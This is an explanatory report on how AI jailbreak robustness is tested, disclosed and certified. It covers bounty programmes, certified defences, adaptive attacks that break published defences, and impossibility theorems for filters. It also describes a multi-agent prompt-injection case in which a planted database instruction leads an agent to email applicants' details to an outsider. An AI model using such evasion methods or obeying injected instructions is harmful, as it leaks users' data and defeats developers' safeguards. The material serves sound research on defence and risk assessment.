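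OpenAI's public bug bounty programme pays for prompt injections but leaves jailbreaks to private campaigns. To qualify, a prompt injection must work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). A hidden instruction that hijacked one agent in ten wouldn't qualify, although it would be very effective in a mass attack.

0DIN is a bounty programme that isn't tied to one model developer. *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark* (Figueroa, 2025) explains that 0DIN runs every submission against all the models on its list and pays if any of them scores 70% or more. It keeps the jailbreaks and tries them on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though 0DIN had to stop testing Fable 5 early.

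Those 11 don't contradict Anthropic's finding of no universal jailbreaks, because 0DIN doesn't require a jailbreak to unlock most of a dangerous domain. The downward trend is encouraging, but the counts depend on the collection as well as on the model. In July 2025, when 0DIN had about 450 automated tests, it counted 38 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4, far fewer than it later found for Opus 4.7, possibly because the collection had grown. 0DIN also sells a scanner based on the collection, which gives it a reason to stress how many old jailbreaks still work.

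### The dispute over disclosure

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, think the whole arrangement is failing. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they say that most developers have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks, that existing bounties silence participants indefinitely, and that developers grade reports themselves, by rules nobody else can see. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

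Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that concern biological threats, so their claim that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to take a weapons jailbreak goes a little too far. But the form doesn't guarantee payment or specify what the researcher may publish afterwards, so it resolves only part of their complaint.

The NDAs weaken bounties as evidence. Outsiders can learn from an unclaimed prize only if they know that nobody has won it, how many people tried and for how long. Under OpenAI's terms a winner can't announce the win, so the public learns of it only if OpenAI decides to publish. Anthropic has published much more about its own trials, but that was also its choice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the terms may prevent a bounty hunter from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness.

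Self-grading has a similar effect, because the company that would have to admit a failure also decides whether one has occurred. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic may well have been right, but no outside body was responsible for checking.

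Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules, allow appeals to an independent expert and keep their bounties open all year. NDAs would still cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw.

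In the longer term, the two authors want an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, grade them, warn every affected developer at once and publish statistics on how quickly each fixes its flaws. They would base it on the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. The center is the kind of public body that did better than private buyers in Kannan and Telang's analysis. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, but the tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

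Researchers who look for jailbreaks usually break the developer's terms of use, so they could lose their accounts or be sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith or close their accounts. In the May 2026 policy for its public security bounty, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow the rules, but it alone judges whether they acted in good faith, and it makes no promise about their accounts. The programme also excludes jailbreaks and directs them to an email address, so it is unclear whether the promise protects people who send them there.

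Anthropic's newer channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking has looser rules than the weapons programme. It opened after the United States restricted Fable 5, together with a draft scale for grading such reports. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the rules differ because of outside pressure rather than any difference in risk. Risk could still be part of the explanation, because defenders can patch software after a leak but have no comparable fix for a leaked weapons recipe.

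Developers also have practical reasons for keeping bounties closed. Anthropic says that inviting a limited number of people lets it give them timely feedback. Free access to a powerful model also attracts people who don't intend to test it. Cunningham and colleagues excluded participants whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked, because they might have been using the programme for something else, and Anthropic stopped handing out general credits partly to prevent this.

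According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has a more basic objection, that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because jailbreaks take "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Much of the disagreement about secrecy depends on who is right. Software researchers normally wait a few months before publishing, assuming the vendor will have fixed the flaw by then. If a developer can block a jailbreak within weeks, the same rule would work for AI, and a permanent NDA would mainly protect the developer's reputation. But if close variants keep working after each fix, as UK AISI expected with GPT-5.6, publishing the technique could help attackers long after the waiting period ends.

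## Can robustness be certified against attackers who adapt?

Red teams and bounty hunters can show that particular people failed to break a model, but someone deciding whether to release it would rather know that nobody can. In machine learning, a certificate is a proof that no attack within a defined set succeeds, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. An adaptive attacker therefore gains nothing by trying harder inside the set and will look for attacks outside it.

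### Certificates for pictures

Much of the work on certificates concerns image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The obvious thing to certify is that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a way to certify this that works for a classifier of any design.

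A program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and has the classifier label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB an upper bound on the probability for the runner-up. No change smaller than R can then alter the answer, where

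R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A change of size 1 can turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 100 pixels by a tenth of the full range each.

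The method works because changing the picture shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. After a small shift, the old and new clouds of copies still overlap heavily, so the classifier must still give most copies the same label. In the worst case, a shift of size d lowers the winning label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 1.16 equals 2.33 standard deviations of the noise and lowers the probability to one half, at which point another label can win. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier.

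Nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them from samples, and the certificate has a small, chosen chance of being wrong. This is sounder statistical evidence than a series of failed jailbreaks, because the defender draws the noise at random.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

| Size of change ruled out | Pictures with a guaranteed correct label | Pictures labelled correctly with no attack |
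|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Adding more noise extends the certified radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Even the largest radius in the table covers only nine pixels turned from black to white. Rotating the picture or covering part of it usually changes it by more than that, and the certificate doesn't apply to changes beyond the radius.

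### Certificates for prompts

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, applied the idea to language models. At the time, a common automated attack added a string of nonsense to the end of a harmful request. Their defence, erase-and-check, runs a filter on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed a maximum of d tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the whole prompt as harmful. When an attacker has added no more than d tokens, one of those versions is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter would have flagged that request.

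This makes the guarantee easy to measure, because the researchers only had to run the filter on undisguised harmful requests. The language model Llama 2 caught 92% of them when used as the filter, and a smaller classifier trained for the purpose caught all of them. Each check of a harmless prompt is another chance of a false positive, but with d set to 20, the system classified 97% of harmless prompts correctly using Llama 2 and 98% using the smaller classifier. Kumar and colleagues had trained the smaller classifier on shortened versions of harmless prompts to reduce these errors.

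The number of checks the filter needs depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to 20 added, the filter needs 21 checks if the additions are all at the end, and up to about 2,000 if they form one block anywhere. If the attacker may scatter them, it needs about 7 × 10^20, which is more than any computer could carry out. Kumar and colleagues also describe faster versions that check only some of the possibilities, but these don't provide the guarantee.

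A bigger weakness is that an attacker can reword the request. Translating it or turning it into a story changes most of its tokens, so the result lies outside any set defined by small edits. For images, a small change is a reasonable proxy for one that leaves what a person sees unchanged, but text has no such measure. Two prompts can ask for the same thing without sharing a word, and deleting the word "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning. Jailbreakers also have no reason to keep their changes small, since, as Kumar and colleagues note, they don't need to hide them from a human reader. Stopping a reworded attack depends on whether the filter recognises a harmful request in unfamiliar words, which the certificate doesn't cover.

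Later methods have the same limit. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly delete parts of the prompt many times and combine the model's responses. If an attacker has altered five tokens in a 100-token prompt and each sample keeps ten, about 58% of the samples contain none of the altered tokens, so the attacker can't affect them. If the attacker has rewritten all 100 tokens, every sample contains altered tokens. The certificate therefore covers only a limited number of changed tokens. They also report that the defence cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, but that is a test result, and the proof doesn't extend to other kinds of attack. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses this whole family of defences theoretically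 and offers a version that works on models whose internals are secret.

### The record of defences without proofs

Most defences come with test results instead of a proof. Their designers attack them, measure a low success rate and publish it. Other researchers have repeatedly attacked such defences with methods designed for each one, and most of the defences have failed.

Stacking defences has not reliably helped. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak defences for image classifiers did not make them much harder for an adaptive attacker to beat.

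*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Their designers had all claimed that the defences would hold against an attacker who knew everything about them. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, the calculation that shows an attacker which small changes to a picture will do the most damage. The damaging changes still existed, but the usual attacks could no longer find them. Athalye and colleagues used approximate gradients to break six of the seven completely and the other partly. The defence that held up best was adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks while training the model and teach it to resist them. That model still labelled 47% of pictures correctly under attack, which was consistent with its designers' claims.

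By 2020, nearly all designers of defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen recent defences and got around every one using only well-known techniques. Many of the designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

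Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, repeated the exercise on twelve defences for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised most of those rates above 90%. Two defences against prompt injection, which mark or repeat the text the model should trust, had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against a model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%. Of four detectors that screen for malicious text, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a selection of cases where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, human participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time.

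As in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, the attacks succeeded because they were tailored to the defence. The studies provide much less evidence about the resources an attacker would need in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attacks plenty of computing power, gave the search access to the detectors' confidence scores, and tested each defence by itself, without a provider closing attackers' accounts. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three of the larger studies, so the results also reflect what unusually skilled attackers can do. None of the studies refuted a certificate, and Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with proofs. The failures are therefore as much a reason to want a proof as to doubt that one is possible.

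### Proofs that some defences must fail

Theorists have also proved limits on defences. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider the model alone, without classifiers. They treat it as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, in which the bad part has a small weight, α. A prompt that the bad part would be much more likely to write than the good part raises the bad part's weight. If each sentence of the prompt does this by a steady factor, even a tiny α grows quickly. The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the model within ε of the bad part's behaviour, with a length in sentences of

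(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where β measures how strongly one sentence separates the two parts.

In experiments on the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. At 18 and 5, with ε set to 0.1, the prompt must be between four and five sentences long. Making the bad behaviour a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences, and choosing the best of 1,000 sampled answers would add only about one and a half. Training on human feedback seemed to make bad behaviour rarer but also about five times more distinguishable, which shortens the required prompt, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

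The theorem holds only if the bad part remains distinguishable from the good part however long the prompt gets, and keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt. People often leave out these conditions and summarise the theorem as "any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be elicited". The theorem also scores behaviour one sentence at a time, so it doesn't show that a model would give a long and correct technical answer. The experiments tested traits such as agreeableness, and the researchers wrote their prompts using a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly. Without such a copy or a good substitute, an attacker might know that a working prompt exists and still have trouble finding it.

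In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examine the limits of filters. They start from Rice's theorem in computer science, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is harmful. Strictly, this applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they also prove a result for real ones. If a model can follow instructions to encode its answer, and the user knows how to decode it, a filter that sees only the encoded answer can't tell a harmful text from a harmless one, so it must allow everything or block everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply any encoding correctly, and the researchers accept that it doesn't cover a filter that reads the request along with the answer.

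Their more practical point is that a user can divide a harmful task into harmless parts. Ransomware, for example, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses, and someone could ask for them in separate conversations. If a filter checks each conversation separately, none of them contains anything it should block. Robustness to jailbreaks doesn't help here, because the user never jailbreaks the model. But the user has to know how to divide the task and combine the parts, so this helps a skilled programmer more than a beginner. A developer that reviews an account's whole history is also more likely to notice.

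In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the idea by having a small language model split multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry into harmless ones, which it put to a larger, filtered model. They measured how much more confident the small model became in the right answer. On biology, the gain was about twice what an automated jailbreak produced, and the small model triggered the filters less often. The gain on chemistry was less consistent. Multiple-choice questions are only a stand-in for laboratory skill, so the test doesn't show how far an attacker would get with a real weapon.

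The same paper proves that a system can limit how much forbidden information leaks over a fixed number of questions, for example by returning empty answers at random. This is a guarantee against splitting, but honest users get empty answers too, and the paper shows that any mechanism of this kind must lose some usefulness.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient filter on prompts can work. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides an instruction in such a puzzle. The model has enough time to solve it, but a filter that must run much faster doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Another theorem extends the result to filters on outputs, even those with more computing power than the model,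 when it is very hard to judge whether an answer is harmful.

These theorems assume that time-lock puzzles are possible, which most cryptographers believe. The result for prompts also assumes that the filter is weaker than the model, as most commercial filters are. The least realistic part is the model, which Ball and colleagues construct to solve the puzzle and obey what it finds. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that attacks which looked artificial in cryptography papers have later worked on real systems. Their theorems also cover only filters without access to the model's internals. The probes that Anthropic and OpenAI use read the model's internal activations, so the proofs don't apply to them, although nothing guarantees that the probes work.

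*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) similarly concludes that a defence wrapped around a model cannot remove every failure if it leaves harmless prompts usable and its treatment of a prompt changes gradually as the prompt changes. A filter that blocks one prompt and passes a nearly identical one may not meet the second condition, so the paper's theorem may not apply to it.

These theorems rule out a general promise that no jailbreak exists, but they don't estimate how much effort an attack would take, except for Wolf and colleagues' result on prompt length. A model could be subject to all of them and still be too hard for most people to break.

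### Guarantees about what an attack can do

A different kind of guarantee limits what can happen when attackers fool the model, as they sometimes will. The best-known example is CaMeL, a design for AI agents that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the original design works.

CaMeL uses two language models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. The first model receives only this request, never the notes, and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the email. The second model summarises the notes but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before each action, the software checks these labels against a policy and allows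 or refuses the action.

If the notes contain an attacker's hidden instruction to forward the user's files, the second model may well be fooled. But the program contains no step that forwards files, and the second model can't add one. This guarantee holds however the attacker words the instruction, unlike the guarantee from erase-and-check, which doesn't cover rewording. An attacker could still make the summary false. If the program takes an email address from the notes, the attacker could also change who receives the message, unless the policy forbids it.

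*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows how a guarantee of this kind can fail. The experiment used three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One gave orders, one read a database of job applicants and one sent messages. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The agent in charge correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but then included them in its written orders to the messaging agent, which trusted orders from that agent. The messaging agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. This happened even though every agent had kept to its own guarantee, because no guarantee covered the system as a whole.

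The researchers' repair keeps instructions and untrusted data in separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent, and 0.0% with the repaired version. Anyone who hadn't seen the attack that worked would have found the 0.2% reassuring. The repair made the agents somewhat less useful, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

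The software also has to enforce the rules properly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that CaMeL can't give strong guarantees about where information will go, because its programs use a restricted form of Python, and Python's flexibility makes this hard to check in advance.

CaMeL's main limitation for decisions about jailbreaks is that it treats the user as trusted. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and the dangerous output may be text instead of an action. Comparable limits for jailbreaks would have to restrict what a user can access. Glukhov and colleagues recommended this in 2023, arguing that developers should rely on access controls and user monitoring, as other areas of computer security do. A developer that removes a laboratory-ordering tool from ordinary accounts can guarantee that no jailbreak will use the tool through those accounts, but not that the model won't explain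 how to do the work by hand.

### Claims with a budget and a date

A developer that can't prove anything about all attacks can still make a limited claim about some of them. For example, it could claim that a team of five experienced testers who can see the classifiers' scores would need more than 1,000 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biology in a particular version of the model. This is more useful than saying "the model is robust", which is too vague to refute. If such a team finds one in 300 hours, the 1,000-hour claim is false. The time budget plays a similar role to the radius in a certificate, but it is supported by failed attacks instead of a proof. A claim in this form can also serve as one step in a safety case.

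The claim also needs an expiry date, because attack methods improve while a model stays in service. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke were all recent, and their designers had tested them by the standards of the time. A sensible claim would lapse after a few months, or earlier if the safeguards changed or somebody published a new kind of attack. The period is a matter of judgement, since nobody has good data on how long such claims usually remain true.

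Auditors can also examine how the developer tested the model. Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence did well only because the attack was weak. For example, attackers who know everything about a defence should do at least as well as those who know nothing, and allowing larger changes to the input should raise their success rate. If the opposite happens, the test is faulty. In jailbreak tests, an auditor should likewise be suspicious if testers who can see the classifiers' scores find less than those who can't, or if testers with ten times the budget find nothing more on a model known to have weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues would add human attackers who know the details of the defence, and a manual check of the apparent successes.

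A weak defence can still pass a good approval process. Most of the designers in the 2020 study could truthfully have told an auditor that they had run adaptive attacks. An audit would have helped only if the auditor was skilled enough to see that the attacks were poor.

### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptography shows that people can reasonably trust a system without a complete proof. Nobody has proved that the encryption in everyday use is unbreakable. People trust it because many years of attacks against a precise claim have failed. The claim specifies what the attacker can see, how much computation is available and what counts as a break, and, as Nasr and colleagues explain, it covers every possible attacker within those limits. Ball and colleagues' impossibility theorem also depends on such a claim, that nobody can speed up a particular calculation by doing its steps in parallel.

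Cryptographers also learn more from failed attacks. They often prove that breaking a new system would require solving an old problem, so earlier failures to solve that problem are evidence that the new system is secure. Nobody has found a comparable link for language models. When a developer releases a new model, the thousands of hours people spent attacking the last one are only weak evidence of the new model's robustness. The safeguards are also partly secret, and experts can disagree about whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

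Developers could make their claims as precise as cryptographers do, but their margin of security would be smaller. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, but they don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Testers have measured the effort needed for jailbreaks in hours or thousands of dollars, which is far closer to a day's work for that cluster than to the work of guessing a modern encryption key.

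### Where the two sides disagree

Nobody in this debate has a proof that covers every jailbreak or thinks that a failed attack proves a model safe. They disagree about whether anyone can define the attacks that matter precisely enough to prove something useful about them. Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees for image classifiers because attackers kept breaking each new defence. Researchers such as Cheng and colleagues are trying to provide guarantees for prompts, and their work will matter more if they can cover changes in wording as well as changes to tokens. Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that this can't succeed for a filter that judges meaning, because an attacker can always put the same meaning in another form. Ball and colleagues also distrust outside filters, but they conclude that the model itself has to exercise judgement, which Wolf and colleagues' theorem suggests is unreliable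 as well.

The dispute over certification is less severe for prompt injection, because a designer can list the actions an agent may take without listing the possible attacks. No published certificate of robustness to jailbreaks covers an attacker who rewords the request, so a developer deciding whether to release a model today has to rely on tests.

Researchers still disagree about what tests should establish. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive attack beats it, and they set no limit on the attacker's budget. This is a good rule for researchers, who want to know whether an idea works, but every model that Davies's team tested would fail it. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly, which allows for a defence that can be broken but requires an estimate of which attackers would still spend the time and money, and how much harm they could do.

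## Turning attacker effort into a limit on risk

Suppose testers find that a model takes 40 hours to jailbreak. Whether that is enough depends on how many people would attack the model, how long they would keep trying and what they could do with its help. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put these together in a formula for each kind of misuse:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

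Making jailbreaks harder reduces the number of people who get the model's help. To argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, a developer has to estimate the formula's other terms and compare the resulting risk with a limit.

### From test results to an argument

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, then lists the safeguards, including those that keep the others working over time. The developer then gathers evidence, plans regular retests, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also suggests asking outsiders to critique the written justification.

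These steps don't specify how much effort is sufficient. The institute addressed that question in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces a paper it wrote with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm, and sets out the argument the developer would need before release.

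The developer's main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards on, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured for example in deaths per year. Three other claims support it. The first is that the assistant is dangerous only because it could help novices cause the harm by one particular route. The second is that the safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that route below the limit. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place as long as the model is in service.

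A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. This threat model leaves out well-funded groups and trained specialists, and the only evidence for leaving them out is experts' interpretation of tests of the AI model's abilities. If the experts are wrong, the developer could measure everything else correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

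Specialists then write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests the model had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

Clymer and colleagues deliberately favour the attackers in this test. The testers are more skilled than novices, may take the requests in any order and may buy jailbreaks on black markets. Contractors earn a bonus for raising the estimated risk and own no shares in the developer. The measured hours should therefore be fewer than a novice would need, which makes the risk look higher than it is.

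### The uplift model

To convert hours into risk, experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D) and how long attackers are willing to work. They also estimate p(t), the chance that someone succeeds after working for time t. The risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers put in. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers, given how long each of them lasts. The developer calculates R with the guarded assistant and again without it, and the difference is the uplift.

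Nobody can observe p(t) for the guarded assistant directly, so Clymer and colleagues start with the unguarded one and delay it. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time needed to get those r requests past the safeguards. Then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

For example, an attacker who makes five requests a day needs 20 days to make 100 requests. If the safeguards add 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. The risk falls because fewer people will work for 50 days than for 20.

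Clymer and colleagues accept that some of the model's assumptions are false, but think a developer can make them all conservative. One is that the number of attempts stays fixed, although a well-known jailbreak might attract new attackers. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, which may not be true of hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that AI adds to risk by increasing the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack, and that none of the four dominates.

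### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model, and that a share e^(−T/10) of them is still trying after T hours. On average, they give up after 10 hours. If a jailbreak takes 1 hour to find, 905 of them find one, compared with 18 if it takes 40 hours.

Suppose someone posts a working jailbreak online and the developer needs two weeks to block it. If people start at an even rate through the year, about 38 start during those two weeks, and all of them can use the jailbreak immediately. Fewer than one of the 38 would otherwise have found a jailbreak. The posted jailbreak therefore lets in about twice as many people as find their own in the whole year.

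In this example, making jailbreaks impossible to find independently would keep out 18 more people, while cutting the patch time from two weeks to one would keep out about 19. Patch time can matter more than attacker effort once that effort is fairly high.

The figure of 38 could be too low, because some of those who gave up earlier might come back when they heard about the leak, or too high, because a project that needs months of help won't be finished in two weeks. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming public, the risk took three months to cross the limit with their example inputs. They warn that the result would differ if a few days of access were enough to cause the harm, which might be the case for an attacker who needs only one exploit.

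The hypothetical developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps a red team working while the model is in service, watching social media and black markets as attackers would. If risk is forecast to exceed the limit, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, but in the simulation it leaves two months to spare.

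To compare the worked example with a limit, suppose that each person who gets past the safeguards has an extra one-in-100,000 chance of carrying out an attack that kills 10,000 people. Each then adds 0.1 expected deaths. The 18 who find their own jailbreak add 1.8 expected deaths a year, and the leak raises this to 5.6. If the limit is 5 expected deaths a year, the model exceeds it only in a year with a leak.

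### Attackers' numbers, persistence and accounts

Expected harm is proportional to the number of would-be attackers, so if the estimate of that number is off by a factor of two, so is the result. Errors in estimating how long attackers persist can matter much more. The table shows how many of the 1,000 attackers succeed under different guesses about when the average attacker gives up.

| Hours needed for a jailbreak | Average attacker gives up after 10 hours | After 20 hours | After 30 hours |
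|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 905 | 951 | 967 |
| 7 | 497 | 705 | 792 |
| 40 | 18 | 135 | 264 |

Persistence hardly matters when a jailbreak takes 1 hour, but when it takes 40, doubling persistence lets in more than seven times as many people. The better the safeguards are, the more the estimate depends on a small group of unusually determined attackers, about whom the least is known. If ten of the 1,000 would never give up, at least ten get through however long a jailbreak takes.

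The Frontier Model Forum says developers and outside researchers have begun to build such models. They use safeguard tests to estimate how much effort an attack takes, and surveys of specialists or structured forecasts to estimate how many attackers there are and how well resourced and patient they are.

Clymer and colleagues count each account ban as extra time that an attacker has to spend. Actually banning the red-teamers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds hours to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts have to adjust that figure, because a real attacker could use illegal methods that the team can't.

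In the worked example, suppose the developer bans an attacker's account after every 20 hours of work, and the attacker needs 8 hours to replace it. A 40-hour jailbreak then takes 56 hours, and the number of attackers who get through falls from 18 to about 4. If a replacement takes only half an hour, the number falls to about 17. Bans therefore do little without identity checks that make new accounts hard to get. They also do little against someone who copies a public jailbreak and gets an answer before the developer notices.

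### Whether a jailbroken model keeps its ability

A developer might hope that jailbreaking a model makes it less useful. Anthropic's tests of its older safeguards gave some support for this, since two jailbreaks sharply reduced Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether the effect lasts as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five sets of biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and expert red-teamers, and 19 disguised the text with some kind of cipher.

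Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as it needed. Stronger models lost less partly because they are better at decoding disguised requests. Across all the models, the loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, at 21.8% on the test that needed the most and 12.0% on the one that needed the least.

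Most of the 28 jailbreaks in these averages don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, but a safety case depends on the ones that do. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique from UK AISI, evaded the biology classifier on 92–100% of a small set of harmful prompts and lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. The versions that were best at evading the classifier degraded the answers no more than the others did. Some elaborate ciphers also evaded the classifier more than half the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third.

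Small losses in accuracy can compound over a long project. Anterola and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances at each stage. If a project needs ten correct answers in a row and the model normally gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance of getting all ten is 35%. A relative loss in accuracy of 7.7% on each answer lowers that to 16%, and a 2% loss lowers it to 28%. An attacker who can check the answers and ask again would lose less.

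Zhu and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in a preliminary test of the model as an agent. A selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. This large loss, on what may be the more realistic task, is the best evidence that jailbreaking still makes a model less useful to attackers. The main results come from harmless multiple-choice questions and one company's models, so they don't settle how much a jailbroken model would help in a laboratory.

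Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume that a jailbreak makes a model any less capable unless they have tested that particular model, jailbreak and task. Clymer and colleagues already follow this advice in their simulation, which treats a model whose safeguards have failed as just as useful as one that never had any.

### How much harm a success would do

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so a developer that used the reported losses would start from a figure 30 times smaller. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number.

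Surveys of experts can partly fill that gap. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 specialists was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Expected deaths would then rise from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

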